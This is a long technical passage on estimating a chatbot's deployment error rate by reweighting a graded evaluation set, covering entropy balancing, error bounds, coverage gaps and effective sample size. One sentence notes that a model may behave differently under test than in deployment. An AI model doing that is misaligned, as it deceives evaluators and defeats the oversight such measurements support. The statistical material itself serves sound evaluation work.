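Estimating the difference between two systems' error rates requires weaker assumptions than estimating either rate alone. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2022) estimates the average effect of a treatment in a new population. It proves that, given a suitable model of who received the treatment, the outcomes needn't be linear in the matched features as long as the treatment's effect is. Comparing two AI systems is simpler because both can run on the same items. If an update lowers a chatbot's error rate by one percentage point on every kind of prompt, the weighted set gives the right improvement even when it gives the wrong error rate for each version.

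A method is doubly robust if either of two conditions is enough to make it correct. Zhao and Percival (2015) proved in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* that entropy balancing has this property. They reweighted untreated people to estimate how treated people would have fared without treatment. In AI evaluation, the untreated people correspond to the graded items, the treated people to the deployment inputs, and the outcome to an error. Their theorem assumes that the recorded features account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and that untreated people exist for every combination of features. Under these assumptions, entropy balancing converges to the right answer as the data grow if either the log-odds of treatment or the average untreated outcome is linear in the balanced features.

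Doubly robust estimators usually fit one model for the weights and another for the outcomes, then use the outcome model to correct the weighted estimate. Zhao and Percival show that a linear correction doesn't change the entropy balancing estimate. The correction is b times the gap between the weighted averages and the targets, and the weights already make that gap zero. They had not expected this result, because the original proposal for entropy balancing included neither model. The estimate also stays within the range of the observed outcomes, so, unlike a linear regression's prediction, an estimated error rate can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

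Double robustness does not guarantee an accurate estimate when both conditions fail. In the running example, linearity apparently fails, so the estimate's accuracy depends on whether the shift is a tilt.

### How far off can the guessed mix be?

The identity in Dymetman's proof, known as the Pythagorean identity, holds for every mix that meets the targets, so it holds for the true deployment mix:

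KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||Q*) + KL(Q*||P).

The left side measures the whole change from the evaluation set to deployment. KL(Q*||P) is the part that the targets require, 0.367 nats in the example, and KL(Q||Q*) is the rest of the change.

Pinsker's inequality converts that remainder into a limit on the error. It concerns the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |Q(x) − Q*(x)| over all x. As Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, explain, two distributions can't differ by more than this distance in the probability of any event. Nor can they differ by more in the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, provided that its average within each cell is the same under both. A conditional error rate is such a quantity. Pinsker's inequality puts the total variation distance at no more than √(KL/2), so

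|deployment error rate − weighted error rate| ≤ √(KL(Q||Q*)/2).

For the mix considered earlier, in which 30% of prompts are both long and non-English, KL(Q||Q*) is 0.020 nats. This gives a bound of 10 percentage points, while the actual error is 0.95 points. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible system, including one that fails on exactly the kinds of prompt that Q* makes too rare.

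Using the measured error rates tightens the limit. Q and Q* have the same average features, so subtracting any linear function a + b·φ(x) from e(x) leaves the gap between the two error rates unchanged. The gap is therefore at most the total variation distance times the range of the remainder. With the best choice of a and b, the remainder in the example is 4.75 points above or below zero for each kind of prompt, a range of 9.5 points. The total variation distance is 0.10, so the limit is 0.95 points, which is exactly the estimate's actual error. The estimate is far off only when e(x) is far from linear in φ(x) and the shift is also far from a tilt.

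All these limits require knowing Q. The marginals determine Q* and KL(Q*||P), but not KL(Q||Q*). In the example, KL(Q||Q*) is zero if 25% of prompts are both long and non-English, and 0.69 nats if none are or if half are, although the two targets are the same in all three cases. At 0.69 nats, the Pinsker bound is 59 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Chen, Chen and Yu describe the target population in this setting as "unidentifiable in general".

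A small minimum relative entropy means only that the targets are close to the old averages, so it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Suppose the targets equal the old averages exactly, with 25% of prompts long and 20% non-English. The minimum relative entropy is then zero, every weight is 1, and the estimate is the original 4.9%. But if all the non-English prompts in deployment are long, the real error rate is 7.75%.

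Adding a correct target never moves the projection Q* further from the true mix Q in relative entropy, and usually moves it closer. Fewer mixes meet the longer list of targets, so the addition can't lower KL(Q*||P). KL(Q*||P) and KL(Q||Q*) sum to KL(Q||P), which doesn't depend on the targets, so any rise in the first is matched by an equal fall in the second. The estimated error rate usually improves too, though it may get worse if two mistakes had been cancelling out.

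### The full range of compatible error rates

Instead of picking one mix, an evaluator can ask for the lowest and highest error rates that any mix with the right marginals could have. This is a linear program, meaning a problem of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares q_c of each kind of prompt c. The task is to

minimise, then maximise, Σ q_c e_c

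subject to Σ q_c φ_c = t, Σ q_c = 1 and every q_c ≥ 0.

With two yes-or-no features, one can solve it by hand. Let θ be the share of prompts that are both long and non-English. Since half of all prompts are long and half are non-English, the shares of long English and short non-English prompts are both 0.5 − θ, and the share of short English prompts is θ. The error rate is

2%·θ + 5%·(0.5 − θ) + 8%·(0.5 − θ) + 30%·θ = 6.5% + 19%·θ.

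No share can be negative, so θ lies between 0 and 0.5, and the error rate lies between 6.5% and 16%. Every value in that range fits the same marginals. The slope of the error rate in θ is the 19-point excess found earlier. If the effects of length and language on the error rate were additive, the slope would be zero and the range would be a single number.

The extreme error rates come from odd mixes of prompts. At 6.5%, every prompt is either long or non-English but not both, and at 16%, every long prompt is non-English and every short one is English. Linear programs generally have solutions like these, which use no more kinds of prompt than there are equality constraints. An evaluator who finds such mixes implausible can rule them out. If θ is known to be between 20% and 30%, for example, the range narrows to between 10.3% and 12.2%.

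Linearity matters here because of linear programming duality. The upper end of the range equals the smallest value at the target t, a + b·t, among all linear functions that are nowhere below the measured error rates. The lower end equals the largest value at t among those that are nowhere above them.

The program has to assign shares to kinds of prompt, using the measured error rate for each kind. If it could weight single prompts, it could put all the weight on prompts that the chatbot got wrong, or all of it on prompts that the chatbot got right. Each of the four kinds includes both, so the range would run from 0 to 100%. The narrower range therefore assumes that the prompts within each kind remain as hard on average as before.

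### Where the association comes from

The projection's estimate of 11.25%, within that range, depends on the assumption that length and language are as unrelated in deployment as in the evaluation set. The evaluation set may not match even the old market in this respect. Suppose the makers had worried about long non-English prompts and collected 150 of them instead of 50, with the same 30% error rate. Long prompts would then be more common among the non-English items than among the English ones, and the projection would preserve that association. θ would be 31.7% and the estimated error rate 12.5%. The chatbot, the targets and the four conditional error rates would be the same, so the estimate would change only because the makers had collected more prompts of one kind. Quotas and borrowed benchmarks can easily create such associations, so it matters how the evaluation set was assembled.

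*balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for adjusting biased samples, warns that after raking one cannot assume that the weighted joint distribution matches the target population's. One can measure the difference where the target's joint distribution is known. Song and Hong did so for a million fictitious Koreans in a dataset released by NVIDIA, comparing the mix of sex, age group and province (204 cells) with the official population register. Raking to the three marginals reduced the total variation distance from 0.0181 to 0.0073. Treating the three variables as independent would have left a distance of 0.0520 even with perfect marginals.

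Here the inherited association was evidently close to the real one. At a distance of 0.0073, differences in demographic mix could shift an estimated proportion by at most 0.73 percentage points, if people within each cell respond as the real population does. But the designers built this dataset to resemble the Korean population, and the three variables are only weakly associated in that population. There is no such reason to expect a close match from an evaluation set assembled for convenience.

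### Properties that nobody modelled

Even a correct joint distribution of length and language may leave out something that matters. For their method MANDOLINE, Chen and colleagues sort the properties of an input into four groups, with the following consequences for the chatbot:

| Group | Affects errors? | Shifts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled | yes | yes | length, which the makers include as a feature |
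| Hidden | yes | yes | whether the prompt contains a contract |
| Irrelevant | no | yes | the date on which the user sent the prompt |
| Unshifted | possibly | no | spelling mistakes, if they stay equally common |

Weighting by the joint density ratio of the modelled and hidden properties is provably enough for an exact estimate. Properties that don't affect errors can be left out, and sometimes must be. For example, every deployment prompt has a later date than every evaluation prompt, so the two sets would have no overlap if the weights depended on date. In a two-variable example with the same problem, the ordinary importance-weighted estimate is always zero, whatever the true value, while weighting on the relevant variable alone gives the right answer. The evaluation set therefore has to cover the deployment inputs only in the properties that affect errors.

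Hidden properties are harmless as long as their mix within each modelled kind of input stays the same. Otherwise they leave a bias. The bound that Chen and colleagues derive for it is

Σ_g Q(g) Σ_h |Q(h|g) − P(h|g)|,

where g stands for the modelled properties and h for the hidden ones. In words, it is the average, over the kinds of input found in deployment, of how much the hidden mix within each kind has changed. Their full error bound has two more terms. One comes from mistakes in the user's corrections for inaccurate feature tests, and the other from limited data. Only the data term shrinks as the evaluation set grows.

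Suppose that 40 of the 200 long English items contain contracts and that the chatbot got 6 of them wrong, along with 4 of the other 160. The error rates are 15% and 2.5%, which combine to give the 5% in the table for the running example. If contracts make up 60% of long English prompts in deployment, the error rate for long English prompts rises to 10%. These prompts have a quarter of the total weight, so the overall error rate is 12.5% instead of 11.25%. The bound allows a bias of up to 20 points, so it is as loose as Pinsker's, and the evaluator can't calculate it without knowing the hidden mix.

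When a property is hidden, the same shift can also count as either a wrong guess at the mix or a changed conditional error rate, depending on what x includes. If x is the whole prompt, contracts have become more common, but the chatbot is as likely to err on each one as before. If x is only length and language, the conditional error rate on long English prompts has doubled. The overall error is the same either way, and a constraint on the share of contracts would fix it, whereas a real change in the verdicts would need a different remedy.

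Cai and colleagues built such a case from US census data. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, without using education as a feature. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which state each person came from. They gave more weight to people whose state was hard to predict, which produced a mix of people common to both states, and compared the model's accuracy in each state on that mix. A substantial part of the drop remained. Reweighting West Virginians to resemble Marylanders in the recorded features would therefore not have predicted that part. A new model trained with education as a feature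 reached 70% in Maryland.

### When the same input gets a different verdict

Sometimes matching more features of the input can't correct the weighted estimate. Suppose a government changes a tax rule after the makers have graded their prompts. A tenth of the prompts of every kind ask about the rule, and the chatbot used to answer them all correctly but now gets them all wrong. Its error rate rises by 10 percentage points, but the weighted estimate stays at 11.25%. A similar problem arises when users apply a stricter standard than the makers did, or when the model behaves differently under test.

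The resulting gap between the two error rates is at most the share of deployment inputs on which the verdict changes, but that share can't be determined from the inputs alone. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a performance change in the usual way, into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the outcomes given the inputs, and then searches each part for subgroups whose performance has fallen sharply. The user decides beforehand how large a subgroup and how large a fall would matter. Like the method of Cai and colleagues, this diagnosis requires outcomes from the new setting.

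An unlabelled sample of deployment inputs can't, in general, reveal such a change. As Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) explain in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, if the inputs have the same distribution as before, any method that uses only inputs should report no change, yet the correct labels might have changed in any way. One therefore has to assume something about the shift. One common assumption is input shift. Another is label shift, in which the correct labels become more or less frequent while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

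Sparse joint shift assumes that the labels and a few features may change together in any way, but that the distribution of the remaining features, given those few features and the label, stays fixed. Label shift, and input shifts confined to a few features, are special cases. For example, a model might predict which customers will leave a company, and over two years departures might rise in some states and fall in others. The assumption holds if, within each state, the other features keep the same distribution among customers who leave and among those who stay.

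We can then infer the labels' new frequencies from the remaining features. Suppose that in one state 60% of leavers and 20% of stayers used to have low wages, and that 40% of the state's customers have low wages now. If the percentages for leavers and stayers haven't changed, half of the customers must be leavers, since 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If leavers and stayers had always had the same wages, we couldn't use wages to estimate the share of leavers. The general theorem requires the distributions of the remaining features to differ enough between labels. It also limits how many features may shift, because if more than half could shift, too few stable ones would be left to identify the labels.

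The resulting weights depend on an item's correct label as well as its features, so they can correct for some changes in the conditional error rate that weights based on inputs alone would miss. Computing them takes more information than the target marginals. In the customer example, one needs to know how wages are distributed within each state, which requires individual deployment records or a detailed table. The assumption can still fail. If low-wage customers become more likely to leave for reasons unconnected with their state, the calculation gives the wrong number of leavers.

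## What if deployment brings inputs the evaluation set lacks?

Reweighting only moves weight among graded items, so a kind of input with no items in the evaluation set gets no weight. The I-projection divides all the weight among the kinds of input the set contains, even if deployment brings others.

The evaluation set must include every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment, but it can also include kinds that don't. Those should get zero weight. As Chen and colleagues note in the MANDOLINE paper, this leaves fewer useful items but doesn't bias the estimate.

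Some gaps are due to chance and others to the way people collected the data. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction for medical trials in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*. A trial may by chance enrol no one of a certain kind, or its rules may exclude them. For the chatbot, a kind of prompt that makes up 0.3% of the source has about a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 items. Collecting more prompts from the same source would eventually fill that gap, but not one left by a sign-up page that accepts only English speakers.

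### Targets that no weights can meet

Suppose the second chatbot's evaluation set lost its 50 long non-English prompts, leaving 600 short English prompts, 200 long English ones and 150 short non-English ones. If the makers expect 60% of deployment prompts to be long and 60% to be non-English, at least 20% must be both, because the two shares add up to 120%. The evaluation set now has no such prompts, so no weights can meet both targets together, although either target can be met alone. When the weights are fitted, the multipliers grow without limit, which reveals that the set lacks a kind of prompt expected in deployment.

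El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, estimate how well a medical risk model would perform elsewhere by reweighting patient records to match published averages. They point out that nobody can verify from those averages that the records cover every kind of patient in the new population. But if no reweighting can match the averages, some kinds of patients must be missing, so they treat such a failure as a warning.

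When exact weights don't exist, their program uses soft constraints instead. These always give an answer, which can hide the fact that the evaluation set lacks some inputs. With the 60% targets and a very heavy penalty for missing them, half the weight would go to long English prompts and half to short non-English ones, for an estimated error rate of 6.5%. If long non-English prompts have the 30% error rate measured in the full set, the real rate is at least 11.2%. The only sign of the problem is the residual imbalance, the remaining difference between the weighted averages and the targets, which is 10 percentage points for each feature.

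### Targets met with a combination missing

Now suppose the makers expect 40% of prompts to be long and 40% to be non-English. These shares needn't overlap, so the remaining items can meet both targets:

| Kind of prompt | Items | Weight per item | Weighted share | Share in deployment if length and language are independent | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 600 | 0.32 | 20% | 36% | 2% |
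| Long, English | 200 | 1.90 | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| Short, other language | 150 | 2.53 | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Long, other language | 0 | none | 0% | 16% | 30% |

The estimated error rate is 5.6%. If length and language are independent in deployment, the true rate is 8.6%, which is also what the full evaluation set would have given for these targets. Yet the solution shows no obvious sign of a problem. It meets both targets exactly, every remaining item has a positive weight, and the multipliers, 1.79 and 2.08, are unremarkable. A set ten times as large with the same gap would give the same 5.6%.

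The weights meet the target for long prompts entirely with English ones, and the target for non-English prompts entirely with short ones. Write θ for the missing prompts' share of deployment and e for the chatbot's error rate on them. Then

deployment error rate = 5.6% + θ × (e − 11%).

The estimate is right if e is 11%, that is, if the effects of length and language are additive. The makers can no longer check this, because the items they would need are now missing.

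Such gaps are more likely when features are strongly related. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California. Exposures to five of the seven classes of pesticide had pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. Lowering one exposure while keeping the others the same would therefore produce combinations that hardly occur in the data, even though the data cover each exposure well on its own. An evaluation set in which nearly every long prompt contains code would have a similar weakness.

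Raking can meet its margins even when a group is missing from the sample. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, drew repeated samples from a Korean media survey and raked them to the full survey's shares by sex, age band and education. With samples of 50 people, raking missed its margins in 13.5% of draws. When Kim removed everyone in one of the 14 combinations of sex and age, the figure rose to 24.9%, so raking still met its margins in three quarters of these samples. Failures fell to about 1% with 100 people and practically zero with 200 or more. Larger samples have enough other combinations to make up the margins, so a missing group rarely shows up as a raking failure.

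### Gaps that do not affect errors

A gap in the evaluation set is harmless if the missing property doesn't affect errors. In the two-variable example from Chen and colleagues, the variable that doesn't affect errors lies between 0 and 1 in evaluation and between −1 and 0 in deployment.

The evaluation set can't fully settle whether a property is irrelevant. In the example, an evaluator could check that errors don't vary as the variable goes from 0 to 1, but would need other knowledge, such as how the system works, to claim that they stay the same below 0.

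*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when this judgement is wrong. It used a trial comparing two text messages, one offering a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other directing people to walk-in testing. The researchers kept only the trial's men, so that the data lacked women. Among these men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test, compared with 21% of those directed to walk-in testing. The researchers then estimated the benefit of offering kits at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Leaving gender out of the adjustment made the targets easy to meet but overstated the benefit, because the kits had worked better for men.

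### How wrong can the estimate be?

Without assuming anything about the missing inputs, an evaluator can still limit the total error rate. Let ε be the share of deployment inputs that the evaluation set doesn't cover, and R the error rate on the deployment inputs that it does. The error rate on the uncovered inputs must be somewhere between 0 and 100%, so

(1 − ε)R ≤ deployment error rate ≤ (1 − ε)R + ε.

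In their paper on the testing trial, Zivich and colleagues describe setting every missing outcome to 0, then to 1, and reporting both results. The two results always differ by ε, however many items the evaluator has graded.

In the 40% example with length and language independent, ε is 16% and R is 4.6%. The range is 3.8% to 19.8%, which includes the real rate of 8.6%. R is lower than the 5.6% found above because the 40% targets describe all deployment prompts, whereas only 24 of every 84 covered prompts (28.6%) are long, and the same share are non-English. To estimate R, the evaluator has to remove the missing prompts from the targets first.

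The marginals don't determine ε. Here they allow any value from 0 to 40%, so an evaluator with no other information can only place the deployment error rate between 1.2% and 41.2%. Joint counts, such as a table of prompts by length and language, would determine ε. A random sample of deployment prompts, which needn't be graded, would provide an estimate. With 400 prompts, an estimated share of 16% would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If none of 300 sampled prompts is of an uncovered kind, ε is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

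Koo and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the average outcome can't change too fast as one moves away from the observed data. Each observed point then limits the average outcome at a missing point, and the limits are tighter the closer the two points are. For the chatbot, one might assume that changing one feature changes the error rate by at most 6 percentage points, the largest such change among the remaining prompts. Long non-English prompts would then have an error rate between 2% and 11%, and the total error rate would be between 4.2% and 5.6%. The real total is 8.6%, which falls outside this range because the error rate is 25 points higher for long non-English prompts than for long English ones.

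Koo and colleagues acknowledge that users generally cannot verify that the chosen limit is large enough. In their simulations, the intervals still contained the true value 97% of the time with half the correct limit and 93% of the time with a quarter of it. The chatbot's limit of 6 points is also about a quarter of what it should be, but its errors jump exactly where there is no data.

### Checks and their blind spots

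Here is how some common checks would perform in the 40% example:

| Check | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers and residual imbalance | evaluation set and targets | no warning |
| Design effect of the weights | evaluation set and targets | 1.8, no warning |
| Table of feature combinations | evaluation set | finds the empty cell, but not its share of deployment |
| Classifier separating the two sets of inputs | evaluation set and a sample of deployment inputs | depends on whether it can combine features |

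The design effect measures how uneven the weights are. If the weights average 1, it is the average of their squares. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, recommend it because methods that match averages often become unstable when two populations barely overlap. They suggest that cautious users look for a value well below 10, and the chatbot's weights easily meet that standard. They also compare the distribution of the estimated probability of selection in the available data with that in the target population. Both checks can detect a lack of overlap only in the variables the evaluator has measured. In the paper's experiments, a lack of overlap could also make the proposed upper bound on a model's loss too low.

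Tabulating the feature combinations is simple and finds the empty cell. But ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 cells, so a set of 1,000 items must leave at least 24 empty. Many of these may be combinations that never occur in deployment either. Checking features two at a time is more manageable, with 45 pairs and 180 cells, but can miss a gap that involves three features. A cell that contains items doesn't prove coverage either, as the Thai launch showed.

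A classifier trained to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs can search many features together, and inputs it confidently assigns to deployment may be of a kind the evaluation set lacks. However, a logistic classifier that uses length and language separately, trained on equal numbers of inputs from each set, would give a long non-English prompt only about an 85% chance of coming from deployment. The correct figure is 100% because the evaluation set has no such prompts, but they would look underrepresented to the evaluator rather than absent. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, found that logistic classifiers sometimes rated points far from the original data as more similar to it than nearer ones.

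They prefer an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained only on the original data tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so the size of its reconstruction error is used to measure how much an input differs from that data. The user still has to decide how large the error must be for an input to count as unfamiliar. Neither tool shows whether the unfamiliar property affects the AI system's performance. For example, a classifier with access to dates can separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, even if the chatbot handles both equally well.

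### Claiming less

If the evaluator can't say anything about the missing inputs, one option is to report an error rate only for inputs that the two settings share. The evaluator can use the kind of shared mix on which Cai and colleagues compared West Virginia and Maryland. In it, the share of each input x is proportional to

P(x)Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)].

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of input x in evaluation and deployment. Weighting each evaluation item in proportion to Q(x)/[P(x) + Q(x)] gives a distribution proportional to P(x)Q(x)/[P(x) + Q(x)], which is large only for inputs that are common in both settings and zero for those missing from either. A classifier can estimate the weight, which is the probability that an input came from deployment if both settings contribute equally many inputs. The weight can't exceed 1, so this method avoids the enormous weights that importance weighting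 gives to inputs that are rare in evaluation and common in deployment.

In the 40% example, the error rate on the shared mix is 4.1%, less than half the deployment error rate the makers asked about. More data doesn't close this gap. Koo and colleagues ran simulations that discarded poorly covered cases, a practice known as trimming. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect for the trimmed population 91% to 97% of the time. They contained the effect for the original population 37% of the time with 500 observations and only 5% with 5,000, because larger samples narrowed the intervals around the trimmed population's effect.

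A restricted claim is enough if the system will handle only the inputs that the claim covers. For example, if the makers pass long non-English prompts to human staff, the relevant figure is R, at 4.6%. Otherwise, as Zivich and colleagues argue about the testing trial, someone still has to decide what to do for the people left out, with little guidance from the restricted estimate.

### Predicting the missing errors

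Another option is to fit a model of how errors depend on the features and use it to predict the missing error rate. Here are three simple models that all fit the chatbot's remaining error rates perfectly:

| How length and language combine | Predicted error rate, long non-English | Deployment error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 11% | 5.6% |
| Effects add up in log-odds | 18% | 6.8% |
| Effects multiply | 20% | 7.0% |
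| Rate measured before the removal | 30% | 8.6% |

The additive model gives the same 5.6% as reweighting because reweighting implicitly fills the gap with the additive prediction. The other models come closer, but the remaining data give no reason to choose them. In their paper on continuous covariates, Zivich and colleagues also note that a model can be exactly right wherever there is data and wrong when extrapolated beyond it.

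In Kim's survey experiment, a multilevel model, which learns from all the groups together, predicted the answers of a removed group with an average error of 11.1 percentage points when it had 50 respondents and 4.6 points when it had 800. Using the overall average for the missing group still gave an error of about 12 points with 800 respondents. The conditions were fairly favourable for the model, since Kim removed only one group at a time and people of the same age and the other sex always remained.

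It is riskier to assume that the missing inputs are about as hard as the covered ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested models that predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure. They trained the models on data from four Dutch hospitals and tested them on a fifth, with each of the five serving in turn as the test hospital. In every case, prediction errors were markedly worse among the patients least like those in the training data, a difference that the overall figures did not show.

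Accurate outside information can help. For the trial of text messages, Zivich and colleagues combined a statistical model for men with a simulation of how women would respond. When they took the simulation's settings from the complete trial, the result nearly matched that trial's estimate, with wider uncertainty. Reversing the direction of those settings made the method overstate the benefit. The makers of a chatbot might similarly use an earlier version's errors on long non-English prompts to estimate the current version's.

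How the outside information enters the calculation also matters. Kim first set the missing group's rate to the answers of survey respondents simulated by a language model. The average error stayed at 14.4 points however many real people took part, because none of them came from the missing group and their answers couldn't correct the estimate. Kim later made the simulated answers one input to the multilevel model, so that data from the observed groups determined how much weight the simulated answers received. With the better of two language models, the error at 50 respondents was 8.3 points, compared with 11.1 for the multilevel model without them.

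### Grading new items

The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing inputs and grade them. Another census experiment by Cai and colleagues shows when this is needed. They trained models to predict employment, using data skewed towards people aged 25 or under, then applied them to the general population. When older people were underrepresented in the training data, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When there were no older people at all, reweighting couldn't help, and the researchers had to add data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. These results concern retraining a model, but reweighting is also unable to make up for missing inputs when estimating a model's errors.

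Grading even a few new items can make the estimate much more precise, because the uncertainty in their error rate is multiplied by the uncovered share of deployment. Suppose the makers grade 50 long non-English prompts and the chatbot gets 15 wrong. The 30% error rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, but these prompts make up only 16% of deployment, so they contribute about 1 point to the standard error of the total. Before the makers graded them, their error rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%, which left a range 16 points wide for the total.

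If the system is already in use, the new prompts should be a random sample of deployment prompts of the missing kind. The makers should then estimate the overall error rate as (1 − ε)R + ε × (error rate on the new prompts). If they instead added the new prompts to the evaluation set and raked again, the estimate would depend on how many they had collected. It would be 8.6% with 50 new prompts and 9.8% with 150.

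## What if failures are rare or lie at the extremes?

An evaluation set can contain every kind of input and still have too few of the inputs that most affect the estimate. The second chatbot's full evaluation set has no gap in length or language, but two thirds of its 11.25% estimate depends on only 50 long non-English prompts.

### How many items is a weighted set worth?

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision as the weighted set. The most common formula for it bears the name of the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

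n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. In the running example it is 1,000/2.08, or about 480.

An alternative is n·exp(−KL), where KL is the relative entropy of the weighted set from the original one. Here it gives 693. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses this version to monitor how much a sample is worth. *MDRefine* (2024), which describes a package for reweighting molecular simulations, points out that the two formulas have the same form but use different kinds of average. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) also discusses a stricter formula based only on the largest weight.

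| Divide 1,000 by | Value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic mean of the weights (Kish) | 2.08 | 480 |
| geometric mean of the weights (entropy) | 1.44 | 693 |
| largest weight | 5.00 | 200 |

Both means are averages over the weighted set, in which each of the four kinds of prompt has a share of 25%.

None of these formulas uses the verdicts, so none can show how precise a particular error rate is. For that, write q_c for the weighted share of each kind of prompt, e_c for its error rate and n_c for its number of items. The squared standard error of the estimate is then

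Σ q_c² e_c(1 − e_c) / n_c.

The standard error is 0.7 percentage points for the original error rate of 4.9% and 1.8 points for the weighted estimate of 11.25%. The 50 long non-English prompts account for about 85% of the weighted estimate's variance. An ordinary sample with an error rate of 11.25% would need about 320 items to be as precise, so even Kish's effective sample size of 480 overstates the precision here.

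Elvira, Martino and Robert argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that Kish's formula depends on so many approximations that it is hard to consider it even a reasonable estimate. Martino and Elvira add that nearly equal weights, which give the formula's best possible score, can also occur when every sampled item lies far out in a tail of the target distribution.

### How large a sample does a shift require?

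Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that estimating an average under one distribution from items drawn from another takes roughly exp(KL) items, where KL is the relative entropy of the target distribution with respect to the sampled one. The result applies if the logarithms of the weights don't vary too widely. With far fewer items, even the average weight is likely to be well below its expected value of 1.

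In the running example, the threshold exp(0.367) is only 1.4 items. The 1,000 graded prompts are 693 times that number, and this ratio is exactly the entropy-based effective sample size. Exceeding the threshold by this much doesn't make the estimate precise. The theorem's bound on the average error is 6.5 percentage points here, while the standard error is 1.8 points. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best possible bounds. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out, for rare events, that the main term of the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size.

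Rare failures need a stricter standard, in which the estimate's error must be small relative to the true rate. If one deployment prompt in 100,000 causes a serious failure, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.001 percentage points, but it is useless. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for this standard, in which the target is the distribution of deployment failures alone instead of the whole deployment mix. If all failing inputs have the same weight w and failures make up a share r of deployment, the threshold is w/r items.

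Suppose the one-in-100,000 failures all occur on long non-English prompts, which have a weight of 5. The threshold is then 500,000 items. The makers would have to grade the same number of items to expect one such failure, because these prompts are five times rarer in the evaluation mix than in deployment.

### When no failures have been observed

A group of prompts that produced no errors adds nothing to the estimated error rate, however heavily it is weighted. If the 50 long non-English prompts had produced no errors, the weighted estimate would fall from 11.25% to 3.75%. Its standard error would fall from 1.8 points to 0.7, because the formula above assigns no variance to a group without errors. The estimate would look more precise even though the most heavily weighted group provided less information about its error rate.

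This is a general problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance of an importance-sampling estimate will probably fall below any tolerance by some sample size that doesn't depend on the distributions. The real error may need a far larger sample to shrink, so a small estimated variance doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

An upper limit on the error rate is more informative than an observed rate of zero. If the true error rate on long non-English prompts is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 independent prompts is (1 − p)^50. This chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so the 95% upper limit is about 6%. When there are no errors, dividing three by the number of items gives approximately the same limit. At the target share of 25%, the group could contribute as much as 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

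Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks and traces it to a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1%, it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%. The makers have a sixth as many trials in the group that matters most. When harms are rarer, a test with no harmful answers is very weak evidence for one rate over another. With 520 prompts, that result is 77% as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

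If the chatbot had made no errors on the 1,000 prompts, the unweighted upper limit on its error rate would be 0.3%. The weighted limit would be five times higher, at 1.5%, because all the undetected errors could lie in the group with a weight of 5. In general, when there are no errors, the weighted limit is three times the largest weight, divided by the number of items. The appropriate effective sample size here is therefore 200, not 480.

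### A small shift with a long tail

Numerical features such as length can produce much larger weights. Suppose the lengths of prompts in the evaluation mix, in thousands of tokens, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The share of prompts longer than x is exp(−x). The makers expect a mean of 2 in deployment. Tilting this distribution by exp(ξx) gives an exponential distribution with mean 1/(1 − ξ), so the multiplier ξ is 0.5. The I-projection is the exponential distribution with mean 2, and a prompt of length x gets weight ½·exp(x/2).

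The relative entropy is 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats, which is less than in the running example. Yet the squared weights have an infinite average. The squared weight, ¼·exp(x), grows exactly as fast as the density, exp(−x), declines, so prompts between 100 and 101 contribute as much to the average as prompts between 1 and 2. The average is finite for any target mean below 2. As the evaluation set grows, Kish's effective sample size slowly shrinks towards zero as a share of the items, while the entropy-based version settles at 74%. *Beyond exponential tilting* explains that the two differ because relative entropy averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, large weights.

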